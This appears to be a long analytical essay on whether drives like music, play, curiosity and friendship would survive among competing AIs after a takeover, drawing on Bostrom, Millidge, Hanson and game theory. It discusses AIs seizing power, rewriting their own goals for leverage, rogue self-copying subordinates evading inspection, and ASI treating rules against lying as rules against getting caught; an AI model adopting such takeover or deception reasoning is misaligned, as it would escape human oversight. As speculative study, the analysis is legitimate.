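Repeated dealings can make cooperating more rewarding than cheating. Suppose two AIs each gain 3 units a year by cooperating. One can cheat and gain 5 units this year, but the other then stops cooperating, and the cheat gains only 1 unit a year after that. If each year there is a 50% chance that they will deal with each other again the next year, both choices bring in an average total of 6 units. If the chance is higher, cooperating brings in more.

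Millidge's least obvious condition is that agents have limited computing power. He treats a rule such as "don't steal" as a shortcut that saves an agent from calculating each time whether a theft would provoke retaliation. An agent that could do the full calculation every time would not need the rule. It might still always cooperate, but only because it never found cheating worthwhile.

AIs might not meet these conditions. One could become much stronger than the others, although Millidge notes that being stronger than any one rival is very different from being stronger than all of them combined. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples have less to trade than two humans with many wants each. AIs might also merge instead of trading. If they could read each other's minds well enough to make deception impossible, they would no longer need the drives that make humans detect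 and punish cheats. Better communication and longer memories could make AIs more cooperative than humans and leave them with less use for friendship.

### Planners that don't need to care

In the online discussion of Millidge's talk, one commenter objects that Millidge conflates two distinctions. The first is whether an agent cares about friendship for its own sake or acts like a friend because that helps it achieve something else. The second is whether an agent that acts like a friend for some further purpose does so out of habit or works out each time whether to do it.

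The commenter thinks habits are fragile. As a child, the commenter learned to ask their parents for lifts, and dropped the habit soon after it stopped being useful. Someone who has used the same kind of calendar for five years will switch if a friend suggests a better one. An agent that cooperates out of habit may take slightly longer to betray an ally than one that recalculates every time, but the commenter doesn't regard either as a real friend. Caring about someone for their own sake is much more robust, because it doesn't depend on whether the friendship is useful.

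The same distinctions apply to curiosity. Suppose an AI comes across 100 unexplained sensor readings a year. Investigating one takes 1 unit of resources, and ten of the readings lead to discoveries worth 15 units each. An AI that loves inquiry investigates them all and gains a net 50 units. So does an AI that doesn't care about inquiry but habitually checks every odd reading. A planner that first estimates which readings will lead to discoveries, and is always right, makes 100 estimates but only ten investigations. It gains more than the other two if each estimate takes less than 0.9 units.

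If the discoveries run out, the planner soon stops looking, and the AI with the habit stops once it notices that nothing has turned up for some time. The AI that loves inquiry keeps spending 100 units a year. Limited computing power can therefore make a habit better than a fresh calculation, but it doesn't make a love of inquiry better than a habit.

A love of inquiry could still help an AI compete if agents otherwise tended to give up too soon. If an important discovery comes only after thirty fruitless years, an AI that reviews its habits every year may abandon the search, while an AI that enjoys searching will continue. Animals are an extreme case, because a young animal can't work out what play is for, so natural selection could favour play only by favouring animals that wanted to play. AIs that forecast well would need such a drive less.

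The commenter compares parts of Millidge's talk to a mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber explained art and science as products of a drive to find patterns that make observations simpler to describe. Yudkowsky replied that a machine built to maximise this simplification could do better by generating streams of encrypted data and then revealing the keys to itself. Each key would turn apparent noise into a simple pattern, with no art or science involved. Similarly, friendship and curiosity may be good ways to compete but not the best, and an AI that searches widely enough may find the best ones.

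A commenter who appears to be Millidge mostly agrees, saying that competition can produce good things, as it did in humans, but doesn't always. The commenter adds that AIs might often end up cooperating without including humans or having anything people would recognise as good values. Another commenter compares such a society to a world of corporations, which can make agreements and earn reputations but which nobody values for their own sake.

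The objection may still apply to AIs trained on human text, even though they can pick up human drives whether or not the drives are useful. An essay from early 2026, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, accepts that today's language models get most of their abilities by imitating people and so aren't ruthless by default. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than humans.) But it argues that imitation can't take AIs far beyond what humans already know. To go further, they would have to search for whatever actions produce the results they want, and such a search is ruthless unless something restrains it. For example, an AI searching this way would treat a rule against lying as a rule against getting caught. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain them, but the essay says nobody yet knows how to give AIs an equivalent.

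In the discussion under the essay, its author imagines millions of language models left in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would have to keep deciding which new ideas to retain. The author thinks they could do this reliably only by testing what worked, and that over the centuries the results would replace what the models had learned from humans. A commenter answers that humans in the box would also judge ideas by their results, but their social instincts would stop them from becoming ruthless. Perhaps AIs that began by imitating humans could keep human-like goals in the same way.

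AIs that had taken over would be in a similar position to the models in the box, especially if no humans were left to write new text. A taste for music that came from human text could be diluted in the same way, though the essay discusses ruthlessness, not art. The composer would at least have a reason to prevent that dilution, since it wants the music.

### Whether play pays for animals

Even in animals, the benefits of play have been hard to demonstrate, and play can be dangerous. The biologist Robert Harcourt watched South American fur seals on the coast of Peru, where sea lions hunt the pups. In a 1991 paper he reported that sea lions had killed 26 pups, 22 of which were playing at the time. Pups spent only about 6 per cent of their time playing, so an hour of play was more than 80 times as dangerous as an hour of anything else, though some of that danger came from being in shallow water,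 where sea lions can reach them.

When play is this dangerous, one would expect either that it brings the pups some large benefit or that selection would have made them more cautious. Lynda Sharpe looked for benefits among wild meerkats in the Kalahari Desert. Young meerkats play-fight a great deal, and adults fight in earnest over who gets to breed, so Sharpe recorded how often young meerkats played and followed them into adulthood to see whether the practice helped. In a 2005 paper she reported that the winners of serious fights hadn't play-fought more than the losers. She also didn't find that play made meerkats less aggressive or more likely to leave home with the companions they had played with most. In an earlier experiment, she and her colleagues gave some meerkats extra food, and those meerkats played more, which suggests that play uses energy a hungry animal can't spare.

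Robert and Johanna Fagen studied 19 brown bear cubs in Alaska and reported in 2004 that those that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive to the end of their second. Strong cubs might both play more and live longer, so the Fagens adjusted for the cubs' condition, the supply of salmon and differences between mothers, and the connection remained. However, the sample was small, and the Fagens did not experimentally vary the cubs' opportunity to play.

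These studies suggest that play sometimes does animals more good than harm, but the benefit may differ between species and is hard to measure. Sharpe tested only a few possible benefits, so play might help meerkats in some other way. AIs could probably get the benefits with fewer resources, because copies can share skills. An AI with a billion copies might need only a thousand of them to play. Play would then use so few resources that selection could hardly affect it, but nearly all of the copies would spend their time working.

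### Art as a display of strength

Music isn't on Millidge's list of drives, and exploration doesn't explain it very well. It might instead be useful as a display. A large tail is a handicap that a weak peacock can't sustain, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthy mates. Bostrom considers whether art and play could similarly survive among advanced beings as signals of qualities that are hard to observe directly.

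Suppose AIs that look strong are attacked less often, and that this is worth 4 units to an AI. Staging an enormous concert takes 2 units from a strong AI and 6 from a weak one, which has to divert power from its defences. Only a strong AI gains by staging the concert, so anyone who hears it can infer that the performer is strong. This works only if the concert takes more from a weak AI than the 4 units it would gain. If it took only 3, weak AIs would stage concerts too, and listeners could no longer tell which performers were strong.

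Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that such displays would last. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads or AIs could reproduce by copying themselves. Advanced beings might also need fewer resources to prove their qualities. Lenders today rely more on bank statements than on expensive suits, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. In the concert example, a strong AI would choose an audit that took half a unit over a concert that took 2.

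Bostrom's third reason is that a display can use up a lot of resources without having any value. At potlatch ceremonies among the Kwakiutl, an indigenous people of North America's Pacific coast, rival chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth. AIs could do something similar by burning fuel where their rivals could see it. He says it is an open question whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

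Independent AIs might find it hard to audit one another, because an inspector that can confirm an AI's defences are strong may also learn how to get through them. Until AIs solved this problem, displays of strength could remain useful, and an AI that loved giving concerts would do as well as one that gave them only to look strong. Once audits became safe, the AI that loved concerts would do worse, because it would keep spending resources on them after the other had reason to stop.

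### Tastes that change what rivals do

A taste can also benefit the agent that has it by changing how other agents behave. If a composer is attached to one concert hall, rivals can threaten the hall, but the attachment may also convince them that the composer will fight for it.

Suppose two AIs want the same valley, which is worth 10 units of resources. Each decides whether to fight or hold back. If only one fights, it gets the valley, and if both hold back, they split it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning but loses 8 units of equipment, so on average each ends up 3 units worse off.

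Suppose two AIs care only about resources and can't predict each other. Each does better by fighting if the other fights less than five times in eight, and by holding back if the other fights more often than that. If both fight exactly five times in eight, neither can do better by changing, and each gains about 1.9 units on average.

Now suppose one of them is a composer that values the valley's echoes as much as 20 units of resources. Whatever the other AI does, the composer does better by fighting. If the other AI can see this, it will hold back, because fighting would lose it 3 units and holding back would lose it nothing. The composer then gets the valley without a fight and is 8 units better off, even if it spends 2 units on music. The table gives each AI's average gain in resources after subtracting what it spends on music.

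| | When it meets a composer | When it meets an AI without the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | −5 | 8 |
| AI without the taste | 0 | 1.9 |

When two composers meet, both fight, and each ends up 5 units worse off on average. The taste is therefore most useful while it is rare. If AIs meet at random and the more successful type spreads, the population settles at about 55 per cent composers, where both types gain the same amount. Frequency-dependent selection does protect music in this case.

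If the other AIs can't see which opponents have the taste for music, composers lose their advantage, because the others can respond only to how often opponents fight in general. As long as composers aren't too common, the other AIs fight less often until opponents overall fight five times in eight. At that point, fighting and not fighting both gain 1.9 units, so composers gain no more from the valleys than anyone else and fall behind by the 2 units they spend on music.

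In *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), the economists Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel study this effect in agents whose preferences differ from what determines their success. They prove that in almost every game, some degree of almost any such distortion helps the agent because of its effect on opponents. Selection therefore won't produce a population that cares only about success, and this can remain true when agents see each other's preferences imperfectly. Which distortion helps depends on the game, and it could be spite as well as generosity.

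Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reach a less encouraging result for music in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, any preference can arise, and randomly paired agents play a game. When agents can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, that is, if the players couldn't do better on average by both playing some other strategy. When preferences are hidden, an outcome can be stable only if neither player could do better by changing its own strategy, just as if both cared only about success.

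In the valley, an outcome is efficient if nobody fights. The mixture with 55 per cent composers involves fighting, so it isn't efficient and might not last if other tastes could arise. For example, AIs that fought outsiders but shared with their own kind would avoid the losses that composers inflict on each other.

An AI could also get the composer's advantage by visibly committing itself to fighting for every valley, without caring about echoes. Opponents would hold back just as they do for the composer, and the AI would keep the 2 units that the composer spends on music. A love of music lasts in this game only if agents can't convince others of a commitment that uses fewer units. Humans have trouble choosing or faking their passions, which may be why those passions are convincing. AIs that could edit themselves might have many more ways to commit themselves.

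### Rewriting one's own goals

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider when an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's) would change its own goals. A utility function is a complete description of what an agent wants. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and his co-authors argue that intelligence would affect goals among rivals, because a smart enough AI would see that changing its goals could improve how others treated it.

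In their example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she does something for it first. Alice refuses because she can see that the AI would have no reason to reward her afterwards. If the AI visibly changes itself so that it would hate to break its promise, Alice agrees, and the AI does better even by the standards it had before the change. A reputation for honesty would be less convincing, because an AI that could rewrite itself could cheat now and make itself trustworthy again later. Once everybody knows an AI can make itself honest, choosing not to looks suspicious.

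All this requires that other agents can see the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs that don't want to show rivals all their code could agree on a program that would read it and report only their goals. Such a program could also reveal a taste like the composer's.

The composer would refuse to have its love of music removed altogether, but this argument gives it a reason to accept a partial change. Suppose another AI will form an alliance only if the composer comes to care about the other AI's goals as much as music. The composer expects that it would then put half of its resources into those goals. If the alliance would more than double the composer's resources, the composer would still make more music than before, so it should agree.

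A series of such agreements could end badly. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. They form an alliance and change themselves to want both equally. A powerful third AI then threatens them with war unless they come to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips, as it does. They now value both equally, and peace would allow so many more thumbtacks that they agree. The first AI ends up hating the paperclips it originally wanted, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time.

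To prevent this, the AI could include in the first change a rule against accepting any later change that was worse by its original goal. But partners might trust it less if its old goal still had this much control. They might also fear that it had hidden a program to switch it back later, so both sides would spend resources looking for one.

Harsh competition could remove most of an AI's original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for resources they need to survive. Falling slightly behind is fatal, and no agreement limits the contest. Each AI can attract better allies or deter blackmail by giving a little more weight to goals that help it do so and a little less to its original ones. Its rivals do the same, until almost nothing of the original goals remains. Miller and colleagues compare this to a city where a wizard destroys all the food, then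 offers to free from hunger the 70 per cent of inhabitants who injure themselves most. Nearly everyone unwilling to die ends up mutilated almost to the point of death.

They doubt that the original goal would usually fall to exactly zero, because an AI that wanted paperclips would probably refuse any change that it expected to reduce their number. For the composer, this might mean a world with a little music. It would have lost most of its love of music through a series of bargains it made itself, not through selection.

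Competition for trust could also lead an AI to love music. Other AIs might refuse to ally with an agent that wants only to grow, since it would eventually want their resources too. It could reassure them by rewriting itself to want one good orchestra and nothing more, but wanting a thousand titanium cubes would work just as well and use fewer resources. The AI would end up loving music only if no other way to win trust used fewer resources, or if the AIs it had to convince already loved music.

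### Whether efficient work would be fun

Competition would be least likely to remove enjoyment that was part of the work itself. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves open whether uploads would be most productive when happy.

In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and studies of day-to-day mood give similar results. If moderate happiness has suited humans in most times, places and occupations, that is weak evidence that it might suit future workers too. Bostrom doesn't put much weight on this, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers on the African savannah may not help modified uploads in a virtual world.

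Happiness might also have been useful mainly as a signal. Cheerful people come across as healthy, well liked and confident about the future, which may make them more popular. If so, evolution may have made humans more cheerful than their work required, and the extra cheerfulness could disappear once nobody needed the signal. Bostrom also suggests that happy workers might be more prone to flights of fancy, which would be a disadvantage in most jobs.

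If eagerness made uploads productive, Bostrom thinks their lives could be "quite paradisiacal". At the other extreme, he imagines someone running painfully on a steep treadmill, with no break until they die in 49 years.

After a takeover, AIs would have no owners to choose their moods, but those whose motives made them work best would still gain resources faster. An AI that loved building power stations would do as well as a planner that built them only because it needed electricity. It would fall behind only when no more were needed, because it would want to keep building. The composer could try to make itself love such work so that it enjoyed the years of competition, but this wouldn't produce any music.

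Bostrom thinks it would be valuable for somebody to be able to step in if the workers' lives turned out badly. Nobody could do that among rival AIs with no common authority.

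## Whether a single ruling power would protect these drives

If music earns too little under competition, a government could fund it. Bostrom thinks a power that sets the rules for everyone could make eudaemonic agents, which value things like art and play, as successful as their rivals. He thinks only a singleton, a single power with final authority, could sustain this. He had uploaded humans in mind, but after a takeover the ruling power would probably be an AI or a group of AIs, and it might not care about music.

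### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom sees two ways to save eudaemonic agents from rivals that grow faster. The first is to prevent such rivals from arising. He rejects this as the main remedy because new ones would probably keep appearing, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove those that already exist. But he thinks prevention could help where the harm is clear and avoiding it takes few resources, for example by outlawing the building of powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. After a takeover, AIs might similarly outlaw the building of agents that pursue only growth.

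The second way is to change which agents do well. Bostrom rejects the complaint that this would prop up the weak. He argues that laws and institutions already help determine who is strong.

Suppose every AI earns 20 units a year on each 100 units of wealth. An AI that reinvests everything grows by 20 per cent a year. The composer spends 2 of its 20 units on music and grows by 18 per cent, so its share of total wealth shrinks. If the two AIs own equal wealth, the ruler can stop this by taking 1 unit per 100 from the other AI each year and giving it to the composer, so that both grow by 19 per cent.

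If composers own a fraction q of all wealth, the ruler has to take 2q units from every 100 that the others own. Everyone's wealth then grows by 20 − 2q per cent. The tax takes 0.1 per cent of the other AIs' income when composers own 1 per cent of the wealth, and 9 per cent when they own 90 per cent.

The ruler also has to know which AIs are composing. In the equal-wealth case, an AI that collected the subsidy without making any music would grow by 21 per cent, while everyone else grew by 19. Selection would then favour AIs that produced whatever sound used the fewest resources and still passed inspection. A generous subsidy would also attract AIs that composed only for the money. Music would survive, but AIs might no longer love it, so a ruler that wanted to protect the drive itself would have to examine their motives as well as their music.

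Banning outsourcing would be simpler than taxing it, but Bostrom thinks a ban would waste more. In his outsourcing scenario, specialist modules do many jobs best, and a ban would stop all such outsourcing, while a tax would let the most valuable continue. He would reserve outright bans for the most dangerous types of agent.

The ruler could also limit what some agents may own. A growth-only agent might run a power station in exchange for electricity but have no right to buy one. It could be very productive without gaining a larger share of the world. But the profits would go to whoever owned the station, so this protects music only if the owners like music or the ruler taxes them.

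Governments today see no special need to tax investment so that people will enjoy themselves more, so Bostrom considers whether agents that love music could pay for it themselves. He gives three reasons this might not work. More productive rivals might rob them, either openly or by influencing the law. Their successors might want different things. And even if a million AIs want music to exist in the distant future, one AI's contribution makes almost no difference, so each may leave it to the others. A tax overcomes this last problem because nobody can opt out.

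### Why a local power is not enough

Suppose a power that rules only part of the world adopts this tax, and composers hold half its wealth. Its economy grows by 19 per cent a year, while the economy of a neighbour without composers grows by 20 per cent. If the two economies start out equal, after 250 years the neighbour's has grown by a factor of more than 10¹⁹, and the first power's is about an eighth as large as the neighbour's.

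A tax that pays for music protects composers from other AIs within the territory, but it puts the territory at a disadvantage against rival territories. Bostrom says selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level". The territory's ruling power must eventually drop its policy or become marginal, and it may be conquered. A singleton avoids this because it has no outside competitors.

His claim that only a singleton could control evolution is too strong if defence is easy. A small power that no neighbour could conquer might keep spending resources on music indefinitely, although it would own a shrinking share of the world.

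A singleton, or single ruling power, can take many forms and need not be a world government. Examples in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) include a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and an uploaded human who has become superintelligent and taken over the world. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed it and it included a rule to favour others who did. So could a set of values that all advanced minds came to share. The ruling power must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land. It could otherwise go almost unnoticed by its subjects.

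Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He adds that better surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form, while cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish. However, this trend took place on one planet, which the losers could not leave.

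### A ruler protects what it wants to protect

A ruler without outside rivals can devote resources to music, but it still needs a reason to. If all advanced minds came to share the aim of building the largest possible economy, they might also count as a single ruling power, or singleton, but their music would be no safer than under competition.

A ruling AI that values inquiry for its own sake can spend a billion years studying dead languages without a rival overtaking it. But if it only wants to know the answers, it may give the work to subordinates that feel no curiosity. If it wants to find things out for itself, it may be the only curious mind in the world. It has a reason to keep other curious minds only if it wants them to love inquiry too. Its love of languages also wouldn't protect composers if it had no interest in music.

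A ruling AI indifferent to inquiry would still investigate whatever could help it. It might run out of useful questions sooner than an AI with rivals, because it wouldn't have to stay ahead in weapons research. Music would still use resources that the ruler might want for other things. If the ruler wants as many titanium cubes as possible, every processor used for a concert means fewer cubes, even without rivals. If it wants only to be safe, it may leave some processors idle and not mind who uses them.

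Those idle processors would produce music only if some other mind wanted to compose. One commenter on *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, a transcript of Millidge's talk, argues that no natural force systematically produces goodness, neither competition nor the slack that appears when competition stops.

Now suppose the ruler doesn't care about music, but a billion of its subordinates do. Each spends 2 units a year on it. Removing the taste from one subordinate takes 1 unit, which the ruler would recover within six months. The ruler would still have a reason to leave the taste alone if removing it would damage the subordinates' skills. Millidge suggests that such a ruler might also let some subordinates develop semi-independently, because they could explore ideas it wouldn't have. This would protect unusual minds, but not necessarily their taste for music, since an unusual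 mind without it might be just as useful.

Millidge calls an agent sovereign over some feature of itself if the ruler couldn't change that feature even if it wanted to. These composers aren't sovereign over their taste for music. They have it only because the ruler hasn't bothered to remove it, and the ruler might remove it if processors ran short.

The ruler's goals may depend on how it came to power. An AI that outgrew all the others could have any goal. If many AIs merged into one, each could ask for its own goals to be given some weight. One commenter on Millidge's talk imagines a powerful mind that wants paperclips merging with a weak one that wants staples. The merged mind cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples.

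A 1 per cent weight doesn't guarantee 1 per cent of the resources. If each doubling of either product adds the same amount of value, the merged mind will devote exactly 1 per cent of its resources to staples. If every paperclip is worth as much as the last, and staples take the same resources to make, it will make only paperclips. A composer joining such a mind would do better to ask for a fixed share of the resources than for a weight.

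### Rivals inside the realm

Competition among a ruler's subordinates could eliminate music even if the ruler loves it. Bostrom says a stable singleton, or single ruling power, must regulate its internal affairs so that nobody can challenge its constitution, probably by taxing different types of agent differently.

The ruler would also have to avoid giving processors to whichever copies finish the most tasks, because copies that compose music would lose out. Suppose one copy works for 100 hours and finishes 100 tasks, while another works for 90 hours, finishes 90 tasks and composes for 10 hours. If the ruler judges them by tasks per hour of work, they score the same. Copies might then cheat by preparing for their tasks during the hours set aside for music, so the ruler would have to watch for that.

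Some subordinates might stop serving the ruler and copy themselves instead. Millidge compares this to cancer, in which a cell multiplies and harms the body. Suppose a ruler has a trillion copies, and one of them starts a lineage that doubles every day. If nobody intervenes and there are enough computers, it will have more than a trillion descendants after 40 days. If the ruler catches them after 20 days, there will be only about a million. The ruler can therefore tolerate occasional failures if it inspects its copies often enough and the inspectors don't have the same fault.

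The rogue copies might also work together. Shulman argues that groups of uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group could help solve global coordination problems, but could also increase the risk of overriding human values. Such loyalty would make a ruler's own copies easier to govern, but would make a rebellion much more dangerous if the copies were loyal to a faction instead.

The same inspections threaten copies that compose music if the ruler doesn't want music. Such a ruler would have as much reason to remove a copy that diverts processors to a symphony as one that diverts them to making more copies. Better control over subordinates therefore helps music survive only if the ruler wants it, and otherwise lets the ruler eliminate it.

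### Decay without rivals

A ruler could suppress all competition among its subordinates, but might then become incompetent. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether global governance is more like competitive industries, which keep innovating, or like firms, empires and software, which tend to decay. He gives the example of nuclear power, where strong regulation greatly increased costs and held back the industry's potential.

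*A Brief Chat on World Government*, a dialogue, suggests how the decay might happen. One speaker argues that organisations without rivals still have to avoid destroying themselves, but they gradually sink to the lowest level of competence that lets them do so. They can then survive one crisis but not two at once. If two kinds of crisis each happen independently in one year out of twenty, they will coincide about once every 400 years, and a ruler that couldn't survive both at once would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

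These arguments are mostly about human institutions. An AI could restore an earlier, more competent version of itself, whereas a government can't bring back its best officials after they die. But an old version might not be able to handle a new kind of crisis. Hanson also includes software among the things that rot, so being software doesn't fully protect an AI.

The speaker in the dialogue prefers a coordinating body above smaller units. Bostrom similarly suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it. Rivalry between the units could keep them competent, but it could also make them give up music. The ruling power might prevent this by requiring each unit to spend the same share of its resources on music, much as racing officials can make every car carry the same weight. The units could then compete to build the best power stations without gaining anything by composing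 less.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson worries that stronger governments might let societies function with much less competition, so their cultures could drift further into dysfunction before anything stopped them. He also expects places that direct their stronger governments towards adaptive goals to become much more adaptive. By that standard, music that uses resources without any return may look like dysfunction. A ruler that wanted to keep such music would need to distinguish the waste it valued from waste that only made it weaker.

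### Obedience across light-years

Distance wouldn't much hinder a single ruler within the solar system. Signals take hours to reach the outer planets, and Millidge points out that human empires in the age of sail held together with delays of months. But a ruler's response to a rebellion 100 light-years away would arrive at least two centuries after the rebellion began.

Bostrom's solution is for the singleton to send out only colonists that have a fundamental desire to follow its basic laws. One law would require colonists to give their offspring the same desire. Another would require stricter checks on new colonists as technology improved, so that the chance of disobedience approached zero. The singleton could also put off most of its expansion until it had the technology to create such colonists reliably. It would have no competitors to race, although some distant galaxies would move out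 of reach while it waited.

Suppose each generation of colonists has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the desire to obey. Over a billion generations, which is how many Hanson's short hops could require, a line of colonies would have only a 37 per cent chance of keeping that desire. If the stricter checks instead halved the risk with every generation, the total risk would never exceed two in a billion. But if technology stopped improving, the risk might stop falling too.

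Even obedient colonists could disagree about what a law meant. A law protecting music might be clear to the minds that wrote it, but much less clear to descendants that could not hear and communicated by radio. They might satisfy it by storing a recording that nobody ever played. To prevent this, the law would have to describe what was worth protecting in terms that very different minds could understand.

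According to Millidge, how far a single mind can extend its realm depends on how well it can control the values of the minds it sends out. If it expects a distant colony to turn against its aims, it may prefer not to found one. If the ruling mind disliked music, a remote colony might still have centuries to compose before anyone could stop it.

### Other civilisations

According to Bostrom, a world government isn't a singleton if alien civilisations or independent space colonies are within reach. It would then be in the same position as the local power whose neighbour pursues only growth. Several singletons could exist in the universe, but only if they were too far apart to affect one another.

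After his talk, an audience member asked Carlsmith about this problem. He agreed that a civilisation that had limited competition at home would lose to fully grown, power-maximising aliens, or at least get caught in wasteful arms races with them. But he thinks people are too confident that we will meet aliens. He thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is very rare, and he wouldn't be surprised if there were nobody else within reach.

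Even if no aliens existed, a ruler that wasn't sure of this might arm itself against them, which could leave fewer resources for music. How many resources this used would depend mainly on how easily the ruler could defend itself, since expansion alone would use few if Sandberg is right.

### What so much control would cost

According to Carlsmith, a ruler that wanted to hold back agents that compete by wanting only growth would have to prevent them from arising or stop them before they became strong. This could mean limiting space colonisation, reproduction, new technology or the accumulation of weapons. He compares such a ruler to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Carlsmith finds this kind of control frightening, though he favours some limits on such agents.

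Bostrom is less worried about novelty. He says a singleton could allow experiments and intervene later if they threatened its constitution. That works if the singleton notices the threat early enough to defeat it. A new kind of agent that doubles its numbers every day leaves little time to react, so a cautious singleton may want to stop such agents before they have done anything wrong.

Such caution would probably do more harm to inquiry than to music. An AI that composes symphonies poses no obvious danger, but an AI curious about how minds work may want to build new ones, and some of those might want only to grow. A ruler could therefore protect music while banning the most interesting research. If it also banned new instruments, new styles and new kinds of listener, music would survive in a form that many composers might not want.

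Carlsmith also warns that people who support central control tend to imagine their favourite version and may get a worse one. The ruler might be totalitarian or incompetent. It might make every culture the same, or put an end to learning and exploration. Hanson once worried mainly that a world government would rot, destroy its own civilisation or forbid the colonisation of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values.

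Other states can limit the damage that one bad state does. Bostrom notes that they may overtake or invade it, take in people who leave, pass on their inventions, or inspire reform by doing better. A bad singleton would have no other states to limit its damage in these ways, unless it contained societies independent enough to do so.

Suppose each of ten separate powers has an even chance of valuing music, independently of the others. The chance that none of them values it is less than one in a thousand. If a single power with the same odds ruled the world, the chance that it didn't value music would be one in two. But competition among the ten might later leave none of them with resources to spare for music, while a single ruler that loved it could go on supporting it.

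Bostrom separates his argument that only a singleton could control evolution from the question of what to do now. He warns that creating a singleton could reduce some risks but increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. For AIs that love music, such a regime could be worse than losing to a rival, because a rival might leave a few of them alone near a distant star.

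## Whether rival AIs could agree to leave room for these drives

Rival AIs might be able to protect music without a single ruler by agreeing to compete less, but that depends on what each wants from the competition. Carlsmith distinguishes races that every party would rather avoid from conflicts with agents that want the race itself, and he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't make this distinction clearly enough.

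In an ordinary arms race, the composer and an AI that wants titanium cubes both build missiles because each fears the other. Both would be better off with fewer missiles, since they could use the titanium for organ pipes and cubes. They may find it hard to trust each other, but neither wants the talks to fail. Carlsmith is optimistic that agents can avoid many such races, and he mentions a common hope that better technology will make agreements easier. But a growth-only agent wants the missiles, so the composer can't win it over by pointing out the waste.

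Ending an arms race doesn't oblige anyone to make music, either. If the cube maker invests the titanium it saves and the composer spends some of its own on concerts, the composer still falls behind. Falling behind is safe only if a richer neighbour can't take what the composer has.

### Whether secure property would be enough

If the composer's power stations were safe from theft, it could spend a tenth of its income on music forever, however rich its rivals became. But this arrangement has the same three problems that Bostrom sees with leaving music lovers to pay for music themselves: theft, changing values and free riding.

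Theft could happen through many small raids over a long time. Composers could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. In a world with no room left to grow, losing 1 per cent a year would halve a composer's property in 69 years.

Property rights also don't protect an owner's tastes. Bostrom suggests that agents could guard against unwanted changes to their tastes by making safety pacts. Before changing itself, an agent would give others it trusts the power to undo the change within a set time if they thought its earlier self would have objected. Composers could do this for one another, though if they all made the same change, they might see nothing wrong with it.

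Free riding is a problem for only some of the AIs that value music. An AI that wants to compose benefits directly from what it spends on composing. But suppose a million AIs want composers to exist in the distant future and don't mind who supports them. Each unit paid into a conservation fund is worth 0.01 units to each of them. The payment does 10,000 units' worth of good in total, but the AI that made it gets back only a hundredth of what it spent, so nobody pays. They could sign a contract under which each pays only if all the others do, but then a single refusal would leave the fund empty. If the contract needed only 900,000 signatures, each AI could hope to be among the 100,000 that benefit without signing or paying.

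Even a war over property might not eliminate eudaemonic agents such as the composers. Bostrom points out that intelligent agents can form alliances, unlike plants, where the less efficient of two species competing for the same resources would probably die out. He sees no reason to expect all the eudaemonic agents to be on one side and all their rivals on the other. If agents could scan each other's minds and control their own motives, they might also be able to commit to an alliance permanently. When war broke out, growing coalitions would bargain for the support of uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the coalition that went on to win. Since its members couldn't change sides afterwards, those that survived would be permanently safe.

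Suppose two coalitions each hold 45 per cent of the world's military power and composers hold the other 10 per cent. Whichever coalition the composers join will probably win, so they could demand a tenth of the world for music. If they held only a thousandth of the power, neither coalition would need them much. The composers therefore have to make the deal before their slower growth leaves them weak, and it has to bind both sides equally. Bostrom, who was writing mainly about uploads, calls this route costly and risky. The winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, which the agents could have created without a war.

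### An arms pact between two AIs

An arms race can be treated as a game in which two AIs decide each round whether to arm. The table shows what each gains in one round.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Composer restrains | 3 each | Composer 0, rival 4 |
| Composer arms | Composer 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

An AI gains one more unit by arming, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both arm and get 1 unit each, although each could have had 3 if neither had armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

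If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to arm forever once the other has armed. Suppose each AI counts a gain in the next round at a fraction δ of the same gain now. The fraction is lower if the AI is impatient or thinks the game may end soon. Restraint is then worth:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

An AI that betrays the other gets 4 units now and 1 in every later round:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

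Restraint is at least as good if δ is one third or more. An AI patient enough to plan a takeover would probably have a δ well above that.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. Whenever some outcome is better for every player than a stable outcome of the single-round game, patient players can sustain the better one by threatening to return to the worse one. But the worse outcome also remains stable, because if each AI expects the other to arm forever, neither gains by stopping first. The proof requires every player to prefer the better outcome, so it doesn't help with a player that likes arming.

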